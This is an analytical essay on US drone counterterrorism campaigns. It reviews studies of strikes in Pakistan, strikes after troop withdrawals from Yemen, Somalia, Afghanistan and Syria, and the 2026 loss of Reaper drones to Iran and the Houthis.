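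Signature strikes reduce the need for sources because nobody has to supply a name. They depend instead on many hours of video, which drones are good at providing. Gregory (2016) argues in *Dirty Dancing* that long flights, live video and missiles together shifted air war from destroying fixed objects to tracking people on the move. A drone crew can learn a household's routine from the video without anyone entering the village.

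President Bush reportedly approved the practice in 2008, and it became common under Obama. Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, compare the two presidencies using figures from New America, a think tank that compiles press reports of strikes:

| | Bush | Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 48 | 353 |
| Militant leaders killed per strike | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reported militants killed per leader killed | about 13 to 19 | about 26 to 42 |
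| Reported civilians killed per strike | 2.4 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The third row follows from the paper's other figures. It suggests that strikes increasingly killed low-ranking fighters, as one would expect if crews chose targets by behaviour. The fall in civilian deaths seems to count in favour of signature strikes, and the paper suggests that the period of observation before each one saved lives. It also credits better missiles and tighter rules for the fall.

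The civilian figures are less reliable than the rest. Reporters in Peshawar often cannot identify the dead when the attacker does not know who they were, and many press reports repeated what anonymous officials said. Military documents from the same leak as the Pentagon study show that forces in Afghanistan counted unidentified dead as enemies, even when they were not the intended targets. In counts based on such statements, people killed in signature strikes will tend to appear as militants.

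The worst known case is the strike at Datta Khel, North Waziristan, on 17 March 2011, when missiles killed about 40 people at a large open-air meeting. American officials insisted that the dead were militants. Survivors told researchers from Stanford and New York University that elders had called the meeting to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, that a few Taliban were present, and that the elders had informed the local army post ten days in advance. A gathering of many armed men in a remote place looks much the same from the air whether they are planning an attack or settling a dispute. If the survivors' account is right, the Pakistani army had the information needed to tell the difference.

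Signature strikes also worsen the shortage of intelligence. Killing a target seldom yields documents or prisoners, and after a signature strike the attacker may not even learn who was killed.

### Measuring the value of local knowledge

Pakistan provides the best test of whether local help made the strikes more effective, because the campaign there was long and researchers have studied it closely. The political scientist Asfandyar Mir argued that it did in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (International Security, 2018). In his account, a campaign succeeds when the attacker knows the civilian population among whom the targets hide in detail and can act quickly, before leads go stale, as most soon do. The attacker gains that knowledge from partners' population data, mass interception of phones and long aerial observation.

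Mir used interviews in Pakistan and the United States and data on strikes and violence to study Waziristan in the years 2004 to 2014. After the United States greatly expanded its surveillance and strikes in 2008, al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban lost bases, suffered desertions and split into factions. Mir contrasts this with Yemen, where until 2013 American surveillance was intermittent, the Yemeni state gave poor support and the targeting rules were strict.

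The evidence fits his theory, but the theory combines several factors. In 2008 the CIA got more drones, intercepted more communications and no longer had to ask Pakistan's permission for each strike, and it continued to receive Pakistani intelligence. The campaign in Yemen lacked several of these advantages at once. Neither comparison shows how the Waziristan campaign would have gone with the same drones and no Pakistani help.

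In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), Mir and the economist Dylan Moore measured the programme's effect on violence. They used details of the two governments' cooperation to work out where Pakistan let the drones operate, and compared changes in violence there with changes elsewhere. In the year before the programme, that area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month, a drop of 43 to 62 per cent, and with 51 to 86 fewer casualties.

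Deaths from the strikes could not account for the whole decline. Mir and Moore attributed most of it to fear: militants stopped travelling, stayed off their phones and distrusted one another. Saeed and Spagat report that the two attributed 75 per cent of the effect to militants' anticipation of strikes, which would be about 7 to 10 fewer attacks each month. Informants probably contributed to this fear, as did the sound of the aircraft. The study could not measure how much informants contributed, because the drones flew in the same area where Pakistan had agreed to cooperate.

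Johnston and Sarbahi looked at individual strikes instead of the whole programme. They divided the tribal areas into their seven districts, known as agencies, and counted strikes and terrorist attacks in each one for every week from January 2007 to September 2011, which gave 1,729 observations. Their basic equation is

y = a + b·x + h + e

Here y is the amount of terrorist violence in one agency in one week, and x is the number of drone strikes. The number of interest, b, measures how violence changes with each additional strike. The term a accounts for the agency's permanent features, such as its terrain, h accounts for everything that affected all seven agencies that week, such as a religious festival, and e is random variation.

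The researchers found that drone strikes were associated with fewer attacks. Tribal agencies had 0.88 attacks a week on average, but 0.68 in weeks with a strike. The model also implied that one more strike a week would reduce the number of people killed or wounded from 2.77 to 1.73, though the researchers warned that this was probably an overstatement. Attacks on elders also fell slightly, but there were very few of them. Violence did not move to neighbouring areas. The researchers found no firm evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike.

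The study concluded that remote surveillance and weapons can compensate for a government's lack of physical presence. The data do not establish this, because the equation does not measure local cooperation. The estimate also excludes the effect of any improvement or collapse in relations between Washington and Islamabad, since such a change affected all seven tribal agencies together. The study can show that a strike in Khyber in a given week was associated with less violence there, but not whether a Pakistani officer, a paid villager or an intercepted call had made the strike possible.

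Cooperation also makes it harder to separate cause from effect. Johnston and Sarbahi treated the timing of strikes as close to random because cloud, the supply of drones and officials' working hours all affected it. Saeed and Spagat object that Pakistani intelligence gave the CIA the names of militants who had carried out attacks in Pakistan, so attacks led to strikes as well as the reverse. This means the strikes were not random, although in weekly data it would tend to hide a reduction in violence caused by strikes more than create the appearance of one.

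To get around the problem, Saeed and Spagat used cloud and rain over North Waziristan and the closure of a drone base in Pakistan to isolate changes in the number of strikes that were unrelated to militants' behaviour. They reached the opposite conclusion, finding that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing somewhere in Pakistan within a month and that strikes accounted for 27 to 33 per cent of all suicide bombings from July 2008 to the end of 2016. Weather is a sensible choice for this purpose, but the base closure is doubtful because the eviction from Shamsi came during a wider breakdown in relations that could have affected militant violence in other ways. A study by Anouk Rigterink, summarised by Martin in *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, compared strikes that killed terrorist leaders with strikes that missed them and also found that attacks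 may increase in the months after a hit.

Some of these results are compatible. A strike could reduce attacks in the valley where it fell and also provoke a bombing in Lahore, 400 kilometres away. Johnston and Sarbahi looked only within 150 kilometres of the agencies that drones had struck, while Saeed and Spagat counted suicide bombings across the whole country.

None of the studies isolates the effect of Pakistan's declining help. Strikes fell by more than half between 2010 and 2012, as relations soured after the killing of bin Laden. Poorer intelligence from Pakistan may have been one reason, but many senior targets were already dead, the survivors had become harder to find, and American diplomats were pressing for restraint.

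## What happened when forces on the ground left

In Pakistan, local help declined gradually, so its effect on the strikes is hard to measure. The change was more abrupt in four other countries. The United States pulled its troops out of Yemen in March 2015, Somalia in January 2021, Afghanistan in August 2021 and Syria in April 2026, but it could still strike each country from outside.

| Country | What left | What stayed | Strikes before | Strikes after |
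|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | About 100 special operations troops | Drone bases in Djibouti and Saudi Arabia | 23 in 2014 | About the same in 2015, 44 in 2016 |
| Somalia | About 700 troops | Bases in Djibouti and Kenya, African Union soldiers, short American visits | About 50 in 2020 | About 5 in the next 16 months |
| Afghanistan | All troops, airfields and CIA posts, and the allied Afghan government | Drones in the Gulf, a headquarters of about 100 people in Qatar | 7,423 bombs and missiles in 2019 | 1, in July 2022 |
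| Syria | The last of a force of about 2,000 | A new Syrian government willing to cooperate | Large-scale strikes from December 2025 to February 2026 | At least 1, in June 2026 |

The Yemen counts come from the Long War Journal, an American website that tallies strikes from press reports. The Somalia counts come from US military announcements, which leave out CIA strikes. The Afghan figure for 2019 counts individual weapons, most dropped to support troops in a ground war, so it is not comparable with the one strike that followed.

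### Yemen after March 2015

The last American special operations troops left al-Anad air base in southern Yemen as the Houthi movement, which already held the capital, advanced towards the base. The troops had trained Yemeni counterterrorism units and shared intelligence with them. The civil war deprived the United States of much of its ground intelligence, as Airwars reported that year.

Strikes nevertheless continued to kill al-Qaeda's leaders in Yemen. In June 2015 a drone strike in the port of Mukalla killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, who led the Yemeni branch and was second in command of the whole organisation. He was the sixth major leader of the branch to die in a suspected American attack that year, according to Jewish Journal, and most of the six died after the evacuation.

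*CIA did not know Yemen drone strike would kill al-Qaeda leader* (Miller, 2015) reported, from conversations with US officials, that the CIA had carried out a signature strike without knowing Wuhayshi was there. Other officials told Bloomberg that the agency had tracked Wuhayshi and meant to kill him. Airwars found the first account more likely because of the order of events. Yemeni officials first told reporters of his death, an American official then said that Washington was reviewing its intelligence to see whether it had killed him, and the White House confirmed the death only after al-Qaeda had announced it.

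The Obama administration eased its rules for strikes after Yemen's government collapsed, according to the NZ Herald. Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015) quotes The Washington Post's suggestion that signature strikes would help explain why drone operations had sped up. So although the number of strikes in Yemen stayed steady, the CIA may have known less about the people it killed.

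The collapse that drove the Americans out had also made al-Qaeda easier to find. The group seized Mukalla in April 2015, and its leaders moved openly around the city they now governed. Witnesses said the explosion that apparently killed Wuhayshi came as townspeople were gathering on the seafront after evening prayers.

Small American teams returned to Yemen in 2016 to help forces from the United Arab Emirates, which had driven al-Qaeda out of Mukalla with local allies. In 2017, under President Trump's looser rules, the military carried out more than 120 strikes. That January it also sent commandos into a village in central Yemen, and officials said the purpose was to collect intelligence. One American and more than a dozen civilians died in the raid.

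### Somalia from January 2021 to May 2022

The American troops in Somalia had trained Danab, a Somali commando unit, and helped direct air attacks on al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate. In December 2020 Trump ordered nearly all the American troops to leave, and by mid-January 2021 most had moved to Kenya and Djibouti. Small groups then flew in for short visits, which officers called "commuting to work", to continue the training.

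The military announced no strikes for the next six months. It then announced one on 20 July 2021, a few more that summer and another in February 2022. But on 20 January 2021, only days after the troops left, President Biden had also begun requiring White House approval for most strikes outside war zones. Archambault notes that the July strike went ahead under an exception for defending partner forces. Because the withdrawal and the new rule came so close together, it is impossible to tell from the number of strikes which mattered more.

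*Over-the-Horizon Counterterrorism*, a study for the University of Copenhagen (Hamming, 2023), reports that General Stephen Townsend, who led the US military command for Africa, told the Senate in March 2022 that his forces could not put enough pressure on al-Shabaab from outside Somalia. Townsend said the group had grown stronger and bolder over the past year, which he attributed to weak government in Somalia and the lack of military pressure after the US departure. Keeping 700 US soldiers there could have done little about the weak government.

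In May 2022 Biden approved the return of fewer than 500 troops to Somalia. Officials said that rotating troops in and out was inefficient and put them at risk on each trip, and that a permanent presence would make the fight against al-Shabaab more effective. Two weeks before the decision, the group had overrun an African Union base and killed dozens of Burundian soldiers. But it had also overrun a Kenyan base in 2016, when American advisers were in the country.

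After the troops returned, the number of strikes seems to have depended more on policy than on troop presence. The military declared about 10 strikes in Somalia in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, after Trump returned to office and relaxed the rules again. The number of American troops there was roughly the same in both years.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, later said that his command received about 60 pieces of intelligence on further attacks in the 48 hours before the drone strike. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

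On the morning of 29 August, analysts were watching a compound they had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there and the driver collected a bag. Drones followed the car for eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation and had no connection to terrorism, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The mirage of clean 'over-the-horizon' air strikes*. The New York Times reconstructed the day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues:

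| What Ahmadi did | What the Americans believed |
|---|---|
| Collected his employer's laptop | He had picked up a bag at an ISIS-K safe house |
| Gave colleagues lifts around the city | He was meeting accomplices |
| Filled containers with water to take home | He was loading explosives |

At 4:53 p.m., as Ahmadi parked in his family's courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car. It killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon initially said it had stopped an imminent attack, and cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had contained a bomb. A gas tank in the courtyard was the more likely cause of that explosion. McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its findings. Documents the military released in 2023 show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths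 within minutes of the strike and believed within three hours that at least three children had died.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He found no breach of the law and called the strike an honest mistake. The team had interpreted what it saw to fit what it expected (confirmation bias), and its members had communicated poorly. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss. The Americans never found the Corolla that the intelligence had described. Said recommended that strike teams include someone assigned to challenge the others' conclusions, and that they check more carefully for civilians. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

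The Pentagon called the attack an over-the-horizon strike because the drone had come from outside Afghanistan. Thousands of American troops were still at the airport, less than an hour's walk from Ahmadi's home. Responsible Statecraft argues that anyone on the ground would probably have learned who he was, but these troops could not go out and ask because the Taliban held the city. The Afghan intelligence service had collapsed two weeks earlier, and many of the people who had worked with the CIA were trying to leave. The strike is therefore better evidence of the effects of losing a network of local contacts than of the effects of distance alone.

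Eight hours of video did not make up for that loss, because Ahmadi's movements were all ambiguous and the crew interpreted each of them in light of its first mistake. McKenzie said the threat had left no time to study Ahmadi's habits over a longer period.

### The killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri

Eleven months later, the United States had time to study its target's habits before striking. At 6:18 a.m. on 31 July 2022, a drone fired two Hellfire missiles at the balcony of a house in central Kabul and killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had led al-Qaeda since bin Laden's death. The CIA is thought to have carried out the strike, according to Lanteaume (2022), in *Afghanistan*. The strike is the strongest evidence that a remote campaign can succeed without troops in the country.

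Almost everything public about the hunt comes from American officials, who briefed reporters the next day and had reason to present it well. They said that the government had spent several years following a network of people who supported Zawahiri. In early 2022 it learned that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved to a house in Kabul, and it then identified Zawahiri there. Intelligence officers told senior White House officials in early April. Over the next few months they established that he never left the house but often spent long periods on its balcony. They also studied the house's structure to work out how to kill him without collapsing it on his family.

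Biden examined a model of the house on 1 July and approved the strike on 25 July. By then, nearly four months had passed since the White House first heard of the discovery, compared with eight hours of surveillance before the earlier Kabul strike. Officials said nobody else died. According to Hamming, the drone used a version of the Hellfire that kills with blades instead of an explosion.

Officials said that several independent sources had confirmed Zawahiri's identity, but did not say whether any of them were human. They also said that no American personnel were in Kabul at the time of the strike, which does not rule out an Afghan informant, a foreign intelligence service or an agent recruited before the withdrawal. The officers knew about the household and the building, so a human source is plausible, but intercepted calls and overhead images might have provided much of the same information.

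The flight route is also secret. McKenzie had said earlier that year that the only way into Afghan airspace was through Pakistan. That August the Taliban's defence minister, Mohammad Yaqoob, accused Pakistan of letting American drones through, and Pakistan denied it. If the drone came from the Gulf, the most likely route by far is through Pakistan.

American commanders drew different conclusions from the strike. Joseph Votel, who had led CENTCOM before McKenzie, said it proved the United States could put pressure on al-Qaeda from outside Afghanistan. McKenzie thought Zawahiri's presence in Kabul showed how hard this was without forces there. Hamming calls the strike a standalone success and takes the lack of any others as evidence that targets are hard to hit with so little intelligence.

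Votel was right that a strike was possible, but Zawahiri was an unusually favourable target. He was 71, stayed in one house and regularly stepped outside. American intelligence had been hunting him for more than two decades, and he was important enough to justify months of work by senior officials. The Taliban's victory had probably also made him easier to find by letting him live in the capital. Officers hunting an unknown ISIS-K planner who changes houses every week would have few of these advantages.

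The number of flights needed for surveillance also limits how often the United States could repeat the operation. An orbit over Kabul takes about 5.5 launches a day from Qatar, so continuous drone coverage of one house for four months would take roughly 660 flights. Officials have not said how much of the surveillance of Zawahiri came from drones.

### What commanders could see of Afghanistan

In December 2021 McKenzie gave the Associated Press his rough impression that the United States had perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of its former ability to see into Afghanistan. In written testimony the following spring, quoted by Hamming, he told Congress that the withdrawal had made it harder to warn of attacks and to locate and strike the threats the United States had identified. The military carried out no strikes in Afghanistan between August 2021 and March 2022, and cited a lack of intelligence as a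 major reason.

Losing informants also makes electronic surveillance less useful. Douglas London, a former CIA officer quoted by Hamming, explained that human agents provide the phone numbers, email addresses and social media names that the technology then tracks. CSIS's *Counterterrorism from the Sky?* describes a paradox in which a smaller presence makes the attacker rely more on drones while reducing the intelligence that drones need.

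General Michael Kurilla, McKenzie's successor, told the Senate in March 2023 that he could see "the broad contours of an attack" but sometimes lacked the detail to see the full picture. Since the withdrawal, his command had carried out the Zawahiri strike in Afghanistan and two "non-kinetic" missions there, which did not involve weapons, according to Schogol (2023), in *How effective are US ‘Over-the-Horizon capabilities’ in Afghanistan?*. Kurilla would not describe the two missions in public. He also estimated that ISIS-K could attack Western interests abroad within six months, with little or no warning.

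The United States had some warning of the group's next major attacks. It privately alerted Iran before ISIS-K bombed a memorial ceremony there in January 2024, and it warned Russia before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow that March. These warnings suggest that American intelligence on ISIS-K was better than McKenzie's estimate of 1 or 2 per cent implies. They also fit Kurilla's description, because the United States could know that an attack was coming without knowing where its planners were.

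Other governments caught or killed some of the people the Americans wanted. In April 2023 the White House said that the Taliban had killed the ISIS-K leader behind the Kabul airport bombing, and its spokesman John Kirby called the killing proof that troops on the ground were unnecessary. But Schogol reported that Kirby also said the United States had neither taken part nor given the Taliban any information about him. American intelligence had only confirmed the death. In late February 2025 the United States relied on Pakistan to capture another man accused of helping to plan the bombing. Pakistan caught him after a tip from the CIA and handed him over for trial in early March.

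By April 2024 the United States had carried out one strike in Afghanistan since leaving, according to The Washington Times (2024). News outlets appear to have reported none since. Seth Jones of CSIS told the newspaper that occasional strikes such as the one on Zawahiri were possible from the Gulf, but a sustained campaign needed closer bases.

### Syria, where some troops stayed until 2026

After the Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in 2019, the United States kept about 900 soldiers there. They worked with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led militia that controlled the north-east. Hamming credits this cooperation with helping the United States target several senior militants, including Islamic State leaders. In 2019 the SDF said one of its sources had got close enough to the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, to steal his underwear for a DNA test. Baghdadi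 was living in Idlib, in the north-west, outside the SDF's territory. American commandos raided his house that October, and he killed himself.

Having troops and partners in one part of Syria did not prevent mistakes in another. In May 2023 an American drone strike in Idlib killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old shepherd. CENTCOM announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader and took a year to admit it had misidentified him.

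The United States began to withdraw from Syria in April 2025, after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad. *US-led coalition*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes how American strikes continued into early 2026 in cooperation with both the new government and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF). The strikes included a series of large attacks after an ambush in Palmyra killed two American soldiers and their interpreter in December 2025. The last American convoy left Qasrak air base on 16 April 2026, according to Newsday (2026).

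Two months later, on 19 June, an American airstrike hit a motorcycle in north-western Syria and killed Ali Husayn al-Ulaywi, whom CENTCOM described as a senior member of the Islamic State. ABC News' *Senior Islamic State leader killed by US airstrike in northwest Syria* (2026) reports that it was the first American strike on the group in Syria since February. The United States could therefore still find and hit a moving target soon after leaving, although CENTCOM, which identified al-Ulaywi, had also misidentified Misto.

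It is too early to tell how long this ability will last. Sources recruited while the troops were there may still be reporting, but their information will become less useful as people move and change phones. The SDF announced in August that it would dissolve into the national army (Nerozzi, *US celebrates breakthrough as Syrian paramilitary group dissolves*, 2026). American forces had also left neighbouring Iraq by the end of September, according to CBS News' *U.S. military declares end of anti-ISIS Operation Inherent Resolve in Iraq* (2026). In Syria, the United States now relies mainly on one partner, the government in Damascus. The Taliban have never offered Washington comparable cooperation in Afghanistan.

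### How far the four cases can be compared

Strike counts are a poor measure of what the United States lost by withdrawing. Archambault gives figures from Airwars for two presidencies:

| Country | Strikes under Trump, 2017–21 | Strikes under Biden, 2021–25 | Fall | American troops under Biden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 281 | 99 | 65% | Away for 16 months, then back |
| Yemen | 327 | 23 | 93% | A small number |
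| Iraq and Syria | 16,058 | 39 | 99.8% | Present throughout |

The number of strikes fell most in Iraq and Syria, where the troops stayed, because the Islamic State had lost the territory the coalition was bombing. The figures for Iraq and Syria include only declared strikes, while those for Somalia and Yemen also include alleged ones, but this could not explain such a large difference.

Policy can also reduce the number of strikes without any loss of intelligence. Suppose a president approves a strike only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Let p be the probability that the target is the right person, B the benefit of killing him and C the cost of killing someone else. The president approves if p·B is greater than (1 − p)·C, which means that p must be greater than

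C/(B + C)

If the harm of killing the wrong person is four times the benefit of killing the right one, a strike is justified only if the probability of having the right person, p, is above 80 per cent. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, p has to be above 95 per cent. For example, if intelligence officers produced 40 leads a year, of which 30 passed the 80 per cent threshold and 10 passed the 95 per cent one, raising the threshold would cut strikes from 30 to 10, even though the officers knew as much as before. Losing two-thirds of the leads while keeping the lower threshold would also cut strikes to 10, so the cause cannot be identified from the number of strikes alone.

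Both changes happened in Afghanistan. Responsible Statecraft quotes McKenzie as saying that, as a matter of policy, strikes there would have to meet a higher standard after the withdrawal. Cragin (2024), in *The Elusive Promise of “Over-the-Horizon” Counterterrorism*, used declassified documents to study earlier proposals, from the 1980s and 1990s, for periodic strikes on terrorists. Presidents were reluctant to approve them because each strike carried its own risks, while the benefits would come only from many strikes together. In May 1999, for example, CIA sources reported on bin Laden's whereabouts around Kandahar for five days, but the United States did not fire.

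Nobody has published error rates that would show whether strikes became less accurate after a withdrawal. Errors also happened where the attackers had troops on the ground. CSIS cites an investigation of 103 coalition airstrikes around the Iraqi town of Qayyarah, which found that one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition reported. About half of those deadly strikes had no discernible Islamic State target nearby. According to UN investigators, a French airstrike in Mali killed 19 civilians at a wedding in January 2021, when France had thousands of soldiers in the region. France maintained that it had hit militants.

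The public record is also biased towards successes. The White House announced Zawahiri's death the day after its officials confirmed it, but no government publishes a list of people it failed to find. Commanders do describe gaps in their surveillance, often while asking Congress for more aircraft. In March 2024 Kurilla told senators that he had not received all the surveillance equipment he had requested.

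Even so, the commanders' main complaint about Afghanistan, that they lacked intelligence, is credible. After the airport bombing, Biden promised to hunt down those responsible, and the U.S. government kept a headquarters and a fleet of drones for that purpose, but it carried out only one known strike in the five years after the withdrawal. Caution and the Taliban's own war on ISIS-K probably explain part of this, but the loss of the Afghan government's security services makes missing intelligence hard to dismiss as a cause.

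The contrast with Yemen suggests that losing nearby bases and local partners mattered more in Afghanistan than losing troops. The United States kept up about two strikes a month in Yemen in 2015 with no troops in the country, because it had drone bases a few hundred kilometres away and rules that let it fire at people it could not name. Emirati forces and their local allies later supplied much of the intelligence the Yemeni government had once provided. In Afghanistan, the United States lost its soldiers, nearby runways and local partners within a few weeks, and afterwards it carried out only one strike, on a man who stayed at home.

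## Enemy fire against slow drones and nearby bases

Al-Qaeda and the Taliban had few weapons that could reach a Reaper at its usual height, and Pakistan, which could have shot the drones down, chose not to. For most of two decades, the United States could circle slow aircraft over the same villages and keep them at airfields that its enemies seldom hit hard. Then the Houthis in Yemen began shooting Reapers down. In 2026 Iran did so on a larger scale and also attacked the airfields.

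### Why a Reaper is easy to shoot down

A Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, less than half the speed of an airliner, and has a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres). It can fly above the reach of most shoulder-fired missiles, which can't climb much past 5 kilometres, but truck-launched missiles go far higher. Reapers also often fly low, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

General Atomics designed the Reaper without the missile-warning sensors and decoys that fighters carry. The crew mostly relies on the camera feed, so the first sign of an attack may be a blank screen. A missile travelling at 800 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in about 12 seconds. In that time a Reaper flies 1.3 kilometres, and the satellite link delays any turn by a second or two.

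Circling exposes the drone even more than its low speed does. If a launcher can hit aircraft up to r kilometres away, an aircraft that flies straight over it at speed v is in danger for

t = 2r/v

If the defenders' weapons reach 20 kilometres, a jet flying straight over them at 900 km/h is in danger for 2.7 minutes and a Reaper for 6.5. A Reaper that circles overhead for 13 hours is in danger for 780 minutes, about 290 times as long as the jet. Its lower speed accounts for a factor of 2.4 and the circling for a factor of 120. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew both F-16s and Reapers, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* that any aircraft is very vulnerable while it loiters over an area searching for mobile missile launchers, which was one of the Reapers' main jobs over Iran.

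Some of Iran's air defences find aircraft with infrared sensors, which detect heat and, unlike radar, transmit no signal that would reveal their position. American aircraft have therefore had trouble detecting these systems over both Iran and Yemen. The Washington Times (2026) also attributes Reaper losses to loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target.

Warnings about launchers have to reach the crew quickly. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that his staff realised on the first day of the war that Reapers were at risk. They began using AI tools to pass on top-secret intelligence, a job that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes, according to HeliOps. A Reaper flies 120 to 185 kilometres in that time, far enough to enter and leave a launcher's range. The tools may have saved some drones, but Iran continued to shoot others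 down.

### Losses to the Houthis and to Iran

Counts of Reapers lost to the Houthis differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives at least a dozen in the past few years, and The Washington Times gives 17 over nine years. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) gives more than 20 in 2024 and 2025 alone, which may include Houthi claims that the Pentagon never confirmed. Even the lowest figure shows that an armed movement controlling part of one poor country could repeatedly bring down Reapers.

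The war with Iran destroyed many more:

| Date in 2026 | Reapers lost in the war with Iran | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | about 10 | People familiar with the operations |
| 9 April | 24 | A news report |
| 20 May | nearly 30 | People familiar with the operations |
| 30 June | as many as 30 | The Pentagon's inspector general |
| 13 August | at least 45 | Three US officials |

The March figure appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, and the same magazine published the May figure. The inspector general's figure comes from Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026). The figure of 24 is in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), whose title uses the military's name for the war. The 13 May version of that report lists 24 Reapers and 18 other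 aircraft lost or damaged, for a total of 42. The Washington Times gives the same total but says the report counted 28 Reapers.

In June The Washington Times counted 45 Reapers lost in the Middle East since 2017, 28 to Iran and 17 to the Houthis. The 45 losses reported in August were all in the war with Iran. Adding the 17 lost to the Houthis would bring the total since 2017 to about 62.

The jump from 30 to 45 in six weeks may partly be due to the sources counting different things. According to The Jerusalem Post, a defence official said in July that Iran had shot down roughly 30 Reapers. The August figure also includes drones that crashed after their control link failed. An October update from the Congressional Research Service also gives 45, but it took the number from the August report, so it is not independent confirmation.

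Iran kept destroying Reapers after the heaviest fighting ended. The United States lost more than four a week before the ceasefire of 7 April, and slightly more than one a week from then until mid-August. The day after the ceasefire, the Pentagon said it had destroyed 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The remaining systems, whatever Iran rebuilt, and the weapons of its allies in Iraq and Yemen were enough to keep hitting a slow aircraft.

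### What the losses did to the fleet

The military had about 185 Reapers before the war, 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps, not counting those of the intelligence agencies. By August it had lost about a quarter of them. The Marines lost none, so the Air Force lost about 27 per cent of its fleet.

In May, Lieutenant General David Tabor, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans, told the Senate that the service had about 135 MQ-9s left. That fits a pre-war fleet of 165 and about 30 losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* gives a higher starting figure, 182 in October 2025, which would leave about 17 aircraft unaccounted for. They may have been retired before the war.

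The number of Reapers fell by more than half between fiscal year 2022 and May 2026, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force must therefore have had more than 270 in 2022, and combat with Iran explains less than a quarter of the drop. The service had been letting the fleet shrink because it did not expect the Reaper to survive a war with a major power.

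Tabor said the remaining aircraft could still keep up 56 orbits worldwide, Air Force Times reported. That is 2.4 aircraft per orbit. The standard set is four, and the 189 aircraft that the Air Force had long treated as its minimum would provide 3.4. If the Air Force replaced none of the drones it lost over the summer, the ratio had fallen to about 2.1 by August. An orbit close to its airfield needs little more than one drone in the air at a time, so Tabor's claim is believable if most of the 56 are short-range. Keeping up 56 orbits would still leave few aircraft for training and repair, and even fewer for a distant orbit like Kabul, which needs five in the air.

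### The campaign's "most valuable player"

A week after Tabor's testimony, General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told the House Armed Services Committee that the Reaper was "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war. He said no other aircraft came close to its number of strikes on Iran, but he would not give the number. At the height of the air war, Reapers flew about a dozen orbits over Iran at a time. They looked for missile launchers and other targets that moved or appeared without warning, and either struck them or guided other aircraft to them. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in all, including more than 4,000 of this kind.

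Wilsbach's praise is compatible with the losses because nobody was on board. A flight is worth making if its expected benefit, V, is greater than its expected cost:

V > q·(A + P)

Here q is the chance of losing the aircraft, A is the cost of the aircraft and P is the cost of losing its crew, including any rescue attempt. For a drone, P is zero.

The United States lost about 24 Reapers in 38 days of combat in Iran. If it kept up a dozen orbits throughout, it flew 456 days of continuous coverage and lost one aircraft for every 19 days. At the inspector general's price of around $30 million each, covering one area cost roughly $1.6 million a day in lost aircraft. The true figure is probably higher, because the military may not have kept up all dozen orbits. If a crewed aircraft cost the same and faced the same risk, and a government would pay $500 million to avoid losing its crew, the expected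 loss would be about $28 million a day, and few of these patrols would be worth flying.

The rescue of an American crew in April shows how large P can be. After Iran shot down an F-15E fighter, American forces recovered both airmen. During the rescue, Iranian fire brought down an A-10 attack aircraft, and the Americans destroyed two of their own special operations transports that could not take off. The October list adds four small helicopters that American forces destroyed during rescue operations. Reapers, whose crews needed no rescue when Iran shot one down, also took part, firing at Iranians who came within three kilometres of one of the airmen.

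Cantwell noted that the comparison with crewed aircraft is incomplete because nobody outside the military knows how often each type flew within range of Iranian missiles. Reapers may have fared worse partly because commanders sent them where they would not send a pilot.

A force can still run out of drones. General Atomics closed the Reaper production line in 2025, and restarting it would take two to three years. The company has fewer than 10 Reapers to offer, including about five it could assemble from spare parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. The United States lost about eight Reapers a month between February and August. At that rate, an Air Force fleet of 120 would last 15 months.

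Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American military role, called the Reaper "completely non-survivable in the Middle East" and doubted that the government should spend much on replacing it. A General Atomics spokesman said the war had disproved predictions that the drone would be ineffective in defended airspace, but the company has a financial interest in selling drones. The record supports both Wilsbach, who was judging how useful the existing Reapers had been, and Kavanagh, who was judging whether to buy more. The Reaper did a great deal of work when the Air Force used it as if it were expendable, but it is too expensive and too slow to replace for a longer war of the same kind.

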